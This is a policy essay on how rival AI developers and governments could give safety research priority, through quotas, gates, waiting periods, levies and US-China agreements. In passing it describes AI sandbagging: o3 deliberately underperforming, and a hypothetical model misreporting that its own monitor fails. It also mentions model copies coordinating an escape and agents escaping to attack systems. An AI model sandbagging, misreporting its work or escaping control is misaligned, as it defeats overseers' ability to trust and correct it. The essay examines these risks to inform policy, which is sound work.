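Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Suppose a safety benchmark ranks five models in order of capability, except that the top two are swapped and so are the bottom two. Four models are each one place out, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

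Developers have used both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, in which an AI grader scores models on 80 conversations, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, had a correlation of 0.62. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench was at least as good a measure of capability as a typical capability test. A company could expect to raise its score on either benchmark just by training a bigger model.

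The correlation is a good reason to distrust a rising safety score, but a weak reason to dismiss the research behind it. It is calculated across whole models, so it cannot show whether a particular technique makes a given model safer without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is useful either. Researchers who worry about deception would say that votes on which chatbot people prefer never measured it.

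### Publications, staff, computing and money

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. The annual number grew by 312% over that period, but other AI research grew too, and safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO used a very broad definition of safety, so a narrower one would give a smaller share.

Safety has a larger share at the leading machine-learning conferences, where it rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a count that used an AI model to classify titles and abstracts. This is compatible with ETO's figure, which also covers years before most of the growth and a much wider range of AI research. The mix of topics may matter more than the total. Of about 2,300 safety papers at these conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, the study of how models work internally.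 Only 53 were about monitoring, and nine were about controlling a model that might resist. Researchers publish much of their control work in reports and blog posts instead, but the gap is still striking because developers now rely heavily on monitoring and containment.

Publications are a poor guide to the research done inside companies, because a developer gains goodwill by publishing safety research and may lose its lead by publishing a better training method. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* tried to estimate the share of each developer's research that goes to safety by having an AI model classify the titles of its publications. The paper warns against comparing Google DeepMind's index of papers with the posts that OpenAI and Anthropic choose for their websites, and describes DeepMind's figure as the better guide to how researchers spend their time.

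Organisations working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. These estimates are also rough, because they leave out many university researchers whose employers do not describe themselves as safety organisations.

The best figure from inside a developer comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which estimates that safety work used 6% of the company's AI research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the estimate covers 13–20 July. If paying customers used about a third of Anthropic's total compute, in line with the company accounts that the economist Li Gan cites, safety research used at most about 4% of the total.

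Anthropic calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). But it warns that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A company could therefore have a fifth of its researchers working on safety and still use only 6% of its research computing on it. The 6% figure also covers a single week, so a big training run that started or finished then could have changed it a lot.

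Safety spending is the hardest to measure, because developers do not usually report a separate safety budget. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which provides a target to compare the other figures with.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

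*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that share. They said the team got a much smaller amount from the regular quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

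The promise was also ambiguous. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and a large amount in the fourth year. Even the most generous version would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's computing, because "secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing in the first year and doubled its supply every year, 20 units a year would fall from 20% of the total to 2.5% by the fourth year, and 5 units a year would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

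A share of 1–2% in the first year could therefore fit a reading in which most of the computing came at the end. That defence fails because OpenAI disbanded the team before the end could arrive. A clearer promise would have specified a share of current computing, reported every quarter, with a definition of the work that counted. (Whether rivals should have to meet such a quota is a separate question.)

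### What would more computing buy?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the danger at any later time is multiplied by *e*^(−*S*). Safety research starts with 5% of all computing, which adds 0.086 to *S* each month, so about eight months of research at that rate halves all later danger.

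Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing, because researchers also learn from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If *s* is the share, the rate of learning compared with the starting rate is

*y* = ½ + ½√(*s*/5%)

This formula gives the following results:

| Share of computing for safety | Rate of learning | Months to halve later danger |
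|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 5.4 |

Doubling safety's share of research effort speeds up learning by only about a fifth. In the model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming top experts. Raising the share from 5% to 20% for those 18 months adds as much safety knowledge as nine more months at 5%.

That could still reduce the risk considerably. In Gan's main scenario, the chance that people lose control of AI is 75% if nothing changes. He then lets safety research take computing from customers until they lose up to 11.5% of the value they would have received during those 18 months. That would allow a constant safety share of nearly 15%. Using more of the extra computing early on lowers the chance of losing control to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

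These results depend on guesses about risk, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He interprets the example as implying that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which would make safety research very productive. The main scenario also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date as AI models become more capable. Gan's model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting the odds. For example, time becomes relatively more valuable if extra computing has sharply diminishing returns.

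### What could researchers do with extra time?

Amodei argues that slowing down makes sense now, when it didn't in 2023, because researchers finally have models worth studying. Amodei calls these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

He probably underestimates how much useful research was possible in 2023. In December of that year, OpenAI's Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas, so the weakness of the models was not what limited this research. But nobody could have studied how a swarm of agents divides up an attack until agents could carry one out.

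There is also wide agreement on what researchers need to find out. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore to discuss it. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the work into three areas:

- **Assessment:** measuring dangerous abilities and tendencies, and forecasting harm before it happens.
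- **Development:** specifying what a system should do, training it to do that and verifying the result.
- **Control:** monitoring systems in use, and being able to intervene even if a system resists.

The Consensus also notes that rivals share an interest in some of this research, such as methods for measuring risk. All three areas cover problems that a common standard would need to solve. For example, Alder can't set a reliable pass mark until somebody works out how to test a model that recognises when it is being tested.

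By late 2026, some researchers were working to much shorter deadlines. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains that his team at Anthropic had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already ran monitors based on it, though they were not reliable enough to be its main defence. An extra year might make them reliable, but it would probably not be enough to finish explaining neural networks.

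Time spent on alignment training is most valuable if good behaviour carries over to situations that nobody trained for. Pachocki concedes that developers still have no satisfactory theory of when it will. This also casts doubt on Gan's assumption that safety knowledge never goes out of date. A training method that works on Heron may not work on its successor, so developers would have to retest it on each new model.

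### Do researchers need stronger systems to learn about safety?

The main objection to slowing down is that people learn how to make a technology safe by building and using it. When Leike resigned in 2024, Altman and Brockman replied that safety required "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn describes this approach as concentrating on models under development rather than on theories about future ones.

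The objection has some merit, and Amodei's argument about 2023 relies on the same idea. If researchers had to wait for the models of 2026 to study deception properly, they may have to wait for the models of 2028 to study the next problem. In that case, they would learn less each month during a long halt at one level of capability.

Economic models give different answers about how fast to adopt a technology, depending on how society learns about its dangers. Gan cites one by Joshua Gans in which society learns by adopting the technology, so faster adoption is generally better. In another, by Acemoglu and Lensman, society learns as time passes, so adoption should be gradual. AI safety involves both kinds of learning. OpenAI learned about swarms by running one, but investigators took weeks to work out what the agents had done.

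The objection is much weaker against pacing than against an indefinite halt, because developers would still build stronger models but would have longer to study each one before building the next. Customers would also keep using existing models, which would reveal problems that researchers hadn't thought of.

It does affect when the research should happen. Gan finds that a developer should do more of its extra safety research early, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the later danger. But this can change if safety research quickly becomes more productive as models improve. A developer that expects important failures to appear only in stronger models should keep some of its safety budget for those models.

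### AI systems as safety researchers

Developers hope AI will make up for the shortage of human safety researchers. Lehane says OpenAI aims to build automated researchers that work under human supervision on both alignment and capability, with each generation helping to make the next easier to control.

In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. It did none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic had Claude investigate how staff carried out the tasks and a separate Claude model rate how automated they were, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. In the July week when safety used 6% of research computing, AI-driven research used about 12%, EconoTimes reports.

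These figures cover AI research in general, and AI may help less with safety research. It is easy to check whether a change makes training faster, but harder to tell whether a model has become more honest or only better at appearing honest. An agent that optimises for a measurable result will tend to do better at speeding up training than at making models more honest.

A model could also do poor work on purpose, as OpenAI's o3 did on its chemistry test. If Heron falsely reports that a promising monitor doesn't work, Alder's researchers may abandon a good idea. They could catch some of this by repeating tasks under a neutral description, but only where that description is believable. It would be hard to disguise the purpose of a task that asks Heron to help design its own monitor.

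## How could safety research be given priority across rival developers?

The simplest way for governments to push rival developers towards safety research is a spending quota, but a company can easily evade it by renaming work it already does. A rule that blocks further capability gains until the company shows a safety result is harder to evade, but it needs a test that works. Amodei's waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve the next one, needs less measurement but would probably gain only months.

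| Instrument | Who could impose it | How to check it | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share for safety | Legislators | Audit computing and staff records | Rename other work as safety |
| Gate | A regulator that can block training, or a developer for itself | Have an outsider test the safety result | Train the model to pass the test |
| Waiting period | Legislators, or a developer for itself | Log which model did which research | Make many small upgrades |
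| Levy, public money or joint laboratory | Legislators | Inspect tax and grant records | Cut in-house safety work to match |
| Promise to help a rival | Only the company that makes it | Wait and see | Deny that the rival qualifies |

### A minimum share for safety

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in Science in 2024) proposes that public funders as well as companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Anthropic's 6% of research computing for safety is far below that.

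Suppose a law requires 30% of each developer's researchers to work on safety. Alder has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 work on safety and 150 on reliability, which means getting its AI to finish tasks without mistakes. Alder renames the reliability team "safety", moves 50 other researchers across and reports 300 safety researchers. Its official share has risen from 10% to 30%, but only 5% of its researchers have changed what they do.

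Birch starts in the same position but keeps the old definition and moves 200 people. It gives up four times as much other research as Alder to meet the same rule, so the quota puts the company that takes it seriously at a disadvantage.

Alder might not be lying, because the research that Bengio and colleagues want to fund includes robustness, which means getting AI systems to behave predictably in new situations. The reliability team could fairly claim to work on that. An auditor can confirm that 300 people work where Alder says they do, but would then have to argue about the purpose of every project.

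AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests avoiding the argument by requiring developers to publish the code and results of everything they count towards the minimum, apart from approved exceptions. If Alder counted its reliability team, it would be giving Birch the team's methods. The minimum would start at about 5% of computing and rise to perhaps 25% if the research improved safety without improving capability too much. But companies would keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, so their safety researchers might study less relevant systems.

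Dean and Larsen would limit capability research instead. Their definition of it includes mixed work, so Alder could not avoid the limit by renaming its reliability team. They estimate that holding capability research to 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Each company would log every computing job, AI and human reviewers would classify the logs, and an independent auditor would check the totals. But the limit would not require any safety research, and Alder could use all the freed computing to serve customers.

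Companies could also disguise research as work for customers. Alder could sell a friendly company access to Heron, which the company would use to generate training data and sell it back to Alder. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes banning developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

A quota also doesn't settle whether the computing should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers gives them less service but keeps new models on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also means spending longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's model, once research takes up more than about 64% of computing, cutting capability research harms customers less for the same reduction in risk. In one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing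 spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research should be cut first.

### A gate before further gains in capability

Under a gate, a developer may not build more capable models until it has shown a particular safety result. OpenAI has proposed thresholds that work this way, and Amodei has called for blocking models above set capability levels unless safety has improved to match.

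Requiring developers to meet a safety standard before they train their next model gives safety research priority without anyone having to define the term. Suppose a developer, Alder, cannot train the successor to its model Heron until its monitor catches 95% of hidden misbehaviour. Renaming the reliability team would not improve the monitor, so Alder has to assign people to the problem. If 50 are too few, it will add more, because the rest of the company is waiting for them to finish.

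Anthropic adopted a loose version of a gate in late 2026 by delaying pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. According to Parekh, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including some of its most senior capability leads. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay also helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

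Those are substantial changes for a six-week delay. But Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress to start training, and its research on future models did not stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A gate meant to slow progress has to cover research as well as the final training run.

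A gate also has every weakness of its test, and it steers research towards whatever the test measures. Research that no test measures, such as work on a theory of why models misbehave, will lose staff to research that tests do measure. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that rules based on near-term risk would neglect long-term alignment research. It would therefore make sense to combine a gate for measurable results with a small protected share for research that developers cannot yet measure.

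A fixed limit on computing gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas a gate can hold developers back later, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. Westover thinks waiting that long is reckless and compares it to planning to brake just before a cliff. Thieves could steal a company's methods while it waited at the gate. Rivals also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, but they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now.

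### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75

Biologists tried to put safety first in the 1970s by pausing some of their research. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. They feared, for example, that adding genes from tumour viruses to bacteria could create a new way for cancer to spread. Scientists appear to have kept to the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that matched the risk.

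The pause changed what scientists worked on. Participants at Asilomar wanted riskier experiments to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, but none weak enough existed. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama set out to make some, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, certified his strain in 1976. This safety result let other scientists go ahead with experiments they already wanted to do.

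The NIH enforced its rules mainly through grants, which worked well at universities. In 1977, researchers racing to copy the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for it that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

A company that took no grants had much less to lose. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover private laboratories but passed none, so companies such as Genentech followed the rules voluntarily. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the rules binding on every laboratory within its borders in 1977.

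This weakness would matter far more for AI, because private companies do most frontier research with their own money. A condition on research grants would mostly slow down universities, which are not competing to build AGI. The later history of the DNA rules is more encouraging, because the NIH began to relax them in 1978 as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than people had feared. Restrictions of this kind can therefore be eased when the evidence supports it.

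### A speed limit on recursive self-improvement

Amodei proposes requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, so safety researchers get access first.

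A 60-day wait sets a developer back by less than 60 days, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose Heron makes Alder's research 20% faster than its predecessor did. In 60 days with the old model, Alder does as much research as it would have done in 50 days with Heron, so it loses 10 days. If Heron doubled the speed of research, Alder would lose 30 days. The rule therefore has little effect when new models speed up research only slightly, and more effect as progress accelerates. The AI Futures Project points out that this should make a waiting period acceptable to people who doubt rapid self-improvement will happen, since they would expect little delay.

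The delays add up over several generations of models. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, the figures are about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. All of these delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

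Anthropic's 14-day wait has annoyed people who want AI development to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic would lose control after six more generations of Claude. In that case, the waits would gain humanity only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's commitment is more useful as a trial run than as a delay, because it will show whether staff can separate safety work from capability work before a law requires them to.

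Alder could evade a legally required wait by improving Heron in ten small steps, none of them "significant" enough to trigger it. Lifland's estimates rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every improvement. Alder could also call a project safety research when it mainly speeds up training. To catch this, auditors would need records of what each model did, and embedded evaluators would be well placed to inspect them. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemption for safety research if companies abused it, though safety researchers would then have to wait for the new model too. It suggests a waiting period of about nine months, which would be harder to undermine with small tricks but would burden developers much more.

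### Public money, a levy or a joint laboratory

Governments could also pay for safety research that companies would not do on their own. Besides ordinary grants, Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. For example, a government could promise $500 million for a monitor that catches 99% of hidden misbehaviour in models from three different developers. A university team could win the money, and the government would pay nothing if everybody failed. Because payment depends on a result, this approach needs a good test, as a gate does.

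The money could come from a levy on developers. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $170 million, or about $680 million a year at that rate. (Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the question of taxing AI chips for this purpose.) A tax office can check a company's sales much more easily than an auditor can check whether its research is really about safety. But Alder could pay the levy and cut its own safety budget by the same amount.

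Something similar happened with Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers set up with the federal government in 1987. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that its members together cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year. That may have been efficient if they had been duplicating one another's work. But similar cuts in AI safety research would partly defeat the purpose, so legislators might need to combine a levy with a minimum for in-house research.

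Sematech's members were also reluctant to share the manufacturing methods they competed on. The consortium came to focus on the equipment they all bought from suppliers. A joint AI laboratory might likewise do best with tools that every developer needs, such as secure test environments, monitors and methods for testing them. It would need access to frontier models to avoid studying outdated problems. With that access, it would hold several companies' secrets and attract thieves, as outside auditors would.

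### Testing medicines in children

The United States has used a reward, a requirement and public money to get companies to test medicines in children, another neglected kind of safety research. In the 1990s, most medicines had little or no information on their labels about treating children. Doctors prescribed them to children anyway, often guessing the dose from the child's weight. Companies had little reason to run pediatric trials, because children were a small market and doctors were already prescribing the drugs to them.

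In 1997, Congress offered drug companies six extra months of protection from cheaper copies of a drug, including for adult use, if they carried out the studies in children that the FDA requested. Companies got the extra months even if the drug turned out not to work in children. Since 2003, the FDA has also been able to require such studies for many new medicines. By the early 2020s, the two policies had led to new information about children on the labels of about 1,000 products.

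The reward was effective but badly matched to the value of the research. In a 2007 study of nine drugs, Jennifer Li and colleagues found that the companies' returns, after the cost of the trials, ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million, depending largely on how well each drug sold. Patients and insurers paid for the reward through six more months of high prices.

The requirement cost the public less, but it often let companies finish the studies after the drug was on sale. Thomas Hwang and colleagues found that, by the end of 2017, companies had completed only about a third of the studies that the FDA had required for drugs approved between 2007 and 2014. Neither policy did much for old drugs, which had no protection left to extend and no new application that could trigger the requirement. In 2002, Congress set up an NIH programme to fund studies of these drugs.

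The FDA specified the studies and rewarded companies for completing them, even when the results were unwelcome. An AI regulator could similarly specify an experiment, such as testing whether a monitor still works when the model has information about it, and reward a company for doing it properly and publishing the result. The reward should not grow with the company's sales, and it certainly should not be permission to build a more dangerous model. If the regulator requires the experiment instead, the deadline should fall before release, because developers will have less reason to hurry once the model is earning money.

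### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

A leading company could also give up the race. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This could do more for safety than any quota. A leader with no close rival can take more time to be careful, and OpenAI's researchers could help with the safety work instead of trying to catch up.

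But the trigger is not usable as written, because nobody can measure a project's chance of success, and the Charter does not name anyone outside OpenAI to estimate it or to judge whether the rival shares OpenAI's values. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years. There is a 66% chance that at least one will succeed, but none has a better-than-even chance, so OpenAI would carry on competing with all three. OpenAI could also decide that it was in the lead, and the promise would not apply.

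A workable version would replace the probability with something observable. For example, Alder could promise to help the first rival to cross an agreed capability threshold while meeting the common safety standard. An outside body would decide whether a rival had done both. Alder would also have to specify the help, such as lending half its computing power for safety research. Competition lawyers would need to approve the plan, since it would remove a competitor from the market.

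OpenAI's Charter is still on its website, with no note that the clause has lapsed. However, Altman (2026) omitted the clause from the five newer principles he published in April in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by these five principles.

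The new wording is broader because it could cover a joint pause by several companies, but it only describes what OpenAI expects to happen. Altman promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, yet his post does not mention the old clause. OpenAI has therefore not formally withdrawn its promise to help a rival, but the promise is not reliable enough to plan around.

### What rivals can share

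Developers can share safety findings while still competing. The main question is whether a reckless rival could use a finding to build a more capable model.

Developers can usually share incident reports without revealing how they train their models. Suppose several copies of Heron, a model built by the developer Alder, used a shared file to coordinate an escape. Alder could disclose how they did it, which safeguard failed and how long staff took to notice. Birch, a rival developer, could then look for the same weakness in its own systems. If the escape used a security hole that other companies also have, Alder should tell them privately and publish only after they have fixed it.

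Test methods and negative results are also fairly safe to share, though the test questions are not. Negative results keep rivals from relying on safeguards that don't work. Monitors are harder to share safely. A monitor that detects when Heron cheats on programming tasks is a safety tool, but Birch could also use it to filter its training data and build a model that programs better. Alder might instead publish how often the monitor works and how it fails, and let an evaluator run it on Birch's model.

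Alignment training methods are the hardest to share safely because they can also make a model more useful, as training on people's ratings did. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk in its publication rule because every competitor would get the same gain in capability.

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. A later deal to test each other's models reached the contract stage but then collapsed, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). If an evaluator that both companies trust ran the tests, neither would have to give a competitor direct access to an unreleased model.

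Publishing findings for everyone would also look less like a private arrangement among the leaders. After OpenAI revealed its safety work with Anthropic and Google in September, Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the companies' worries about competition law had made many people suspicious of their motives. A smaller developer that can read the same incident reports has less to complain about, and may need the reports more than the three leaders do.

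## Could the standards reach every country and every developer?

A common standard has to cover every developer that could soon build a model as dangerous as the leaders' own, though it does not have to bind every country. As of December 2026, those developers included several Chinese companies. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test, so American developers could not hold back for long on their own. China's government says it wants AI safety standards too, but it objects to American plans that would also keep China behind.

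### How far behind are the followers?

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

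Open-weight models may lag further behind in hacking ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap had widened again.

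A model half a year behind can still do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

All these comparisons use public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leaders hold back their best models for longer than the followers do, their real lead is probably longer than 93 days.

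### How long could the leaders slow down?

Suppose the followers are *L* months behind and keep advancing at the leaders' usual speed, while the leaders slow to a fraction *r* of it. The gap then shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month, so the followers catch up after

*L* / (1 − *r*) months

With a three-month lag, the followers catch up in three months if the leaders stop, in six if the leaders go at half speed, and in a year if the leaders go at three-quarters speed. In every case, the leaders end up three months behind where they would otherwise have been. Their lead therefore allows at most three months of delay, or six to seven if hacking is what matters.

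Amodei accepts this limit. He writes that a slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, as quoted in Hard Reset's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If the slowdown outlasted that lead, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead, take the risks American companies had avoided, and perhaps gain military dominance. But he hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, and the measured lead is much too short for that.

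### Why the lag would itself change

The formula assumes that the followers' speed doesn't depend on the leaders', which is doubtful. Followers copy published methods, and some train their models on the answers of the leaders' models (distillation). Suppose half of the followers' progress comes from copying, and that half slows with the leaders. If the leaders go at half speed, the followers go at three-quarters speed. They then need 12 months to catch up instead of six, and the leaders' total delay doubles to six months.

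*America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, starts from the claim that no other country can produce a frontier model. That claim holds better for the best models than for those a few months behind. But matching an existing model is easier than developing the next one, and a follower that caught up would no longer have a more advanced model to copy.

China also has far fewer chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States keeps its lead in computing by tightening its export controls and disrupting distillation. In the other, it does neither and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first scenario, but its reasoning is consistent with the arithmetic above, because anything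 that slows the followers gives the leaders more time.

A slowdown could also shorten the lag between the leaders and their followers. Engineers with less to do might move to companies that hadn't slowed down, and customers tired of waiting might switch to them too. The followers could also learn from any additional research the leaders published to prove that they were behaving well.

### What does China say it wants?

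Amodei's September essay asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, fairly pointed out that Amodei admits pacing AI development would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Amodei would reply that American companies can slow down safely only because of that lead.

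China objects to being held back, but its official documents treat AI safety as a real problem. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required providers of public services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the rules exclude models that a company has not offered to the public, so they would not have covered a Chinese equivalent of the model that attacked Hugging Face.

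On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. If "whole life cycle" includes training and in-house testing, the new standards would close that gap.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit anyone to a minimum standard, and a government can warn about a danger while its companies race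 towards it, as has happened in America. But an agreement to slow down is possible only if both sides fear the same thing, and the essay suggests that some influential people in Beijing share that fear.

### The hotline and Amodei's ladder

China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. When President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

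A hotline between the American and Chinese governments could be quite valuable even if they agree on nothing else. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an American attack. A prompt call could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. But the company would first have to notice the escape and tell the American government, which took weeks in the Hugging Face case.

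Amodei would start with agreements to ban narrow, dangerous uses of AI and work up to a limit on the speed of progress. Hard Reset reports that he thinks a treaty against using AI to make bioterrorism weapons is achievable, since China does not want them either. Narrow bans are easy to agree on because neither the US nor China would give up anything it values. A speed limit would require both to give up a lot, so each would need good evidence that the other was complying.

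A ban can fail without inspections even when countries give up little by complying. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it.

Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle trade unless both countries slow down together. Such a threat works only if Washington is prepared to lift the restrictions once China complies. Amodei wants to keep export controls while negotiating, which gives Washington something to offer, but China gains little by agreeing if the controls will stay either way.

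Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust, as long as it sets shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Starting this way makes sense because inspection methods take years to develop, and neither country has to promise anything while engineers work on them.

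### Three designs for an international agreement

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes certifying countries. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an international organisation would check whether its rules and enforcement met an agreed minimum, much as American aviation officials rate other countries' regulators. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips.

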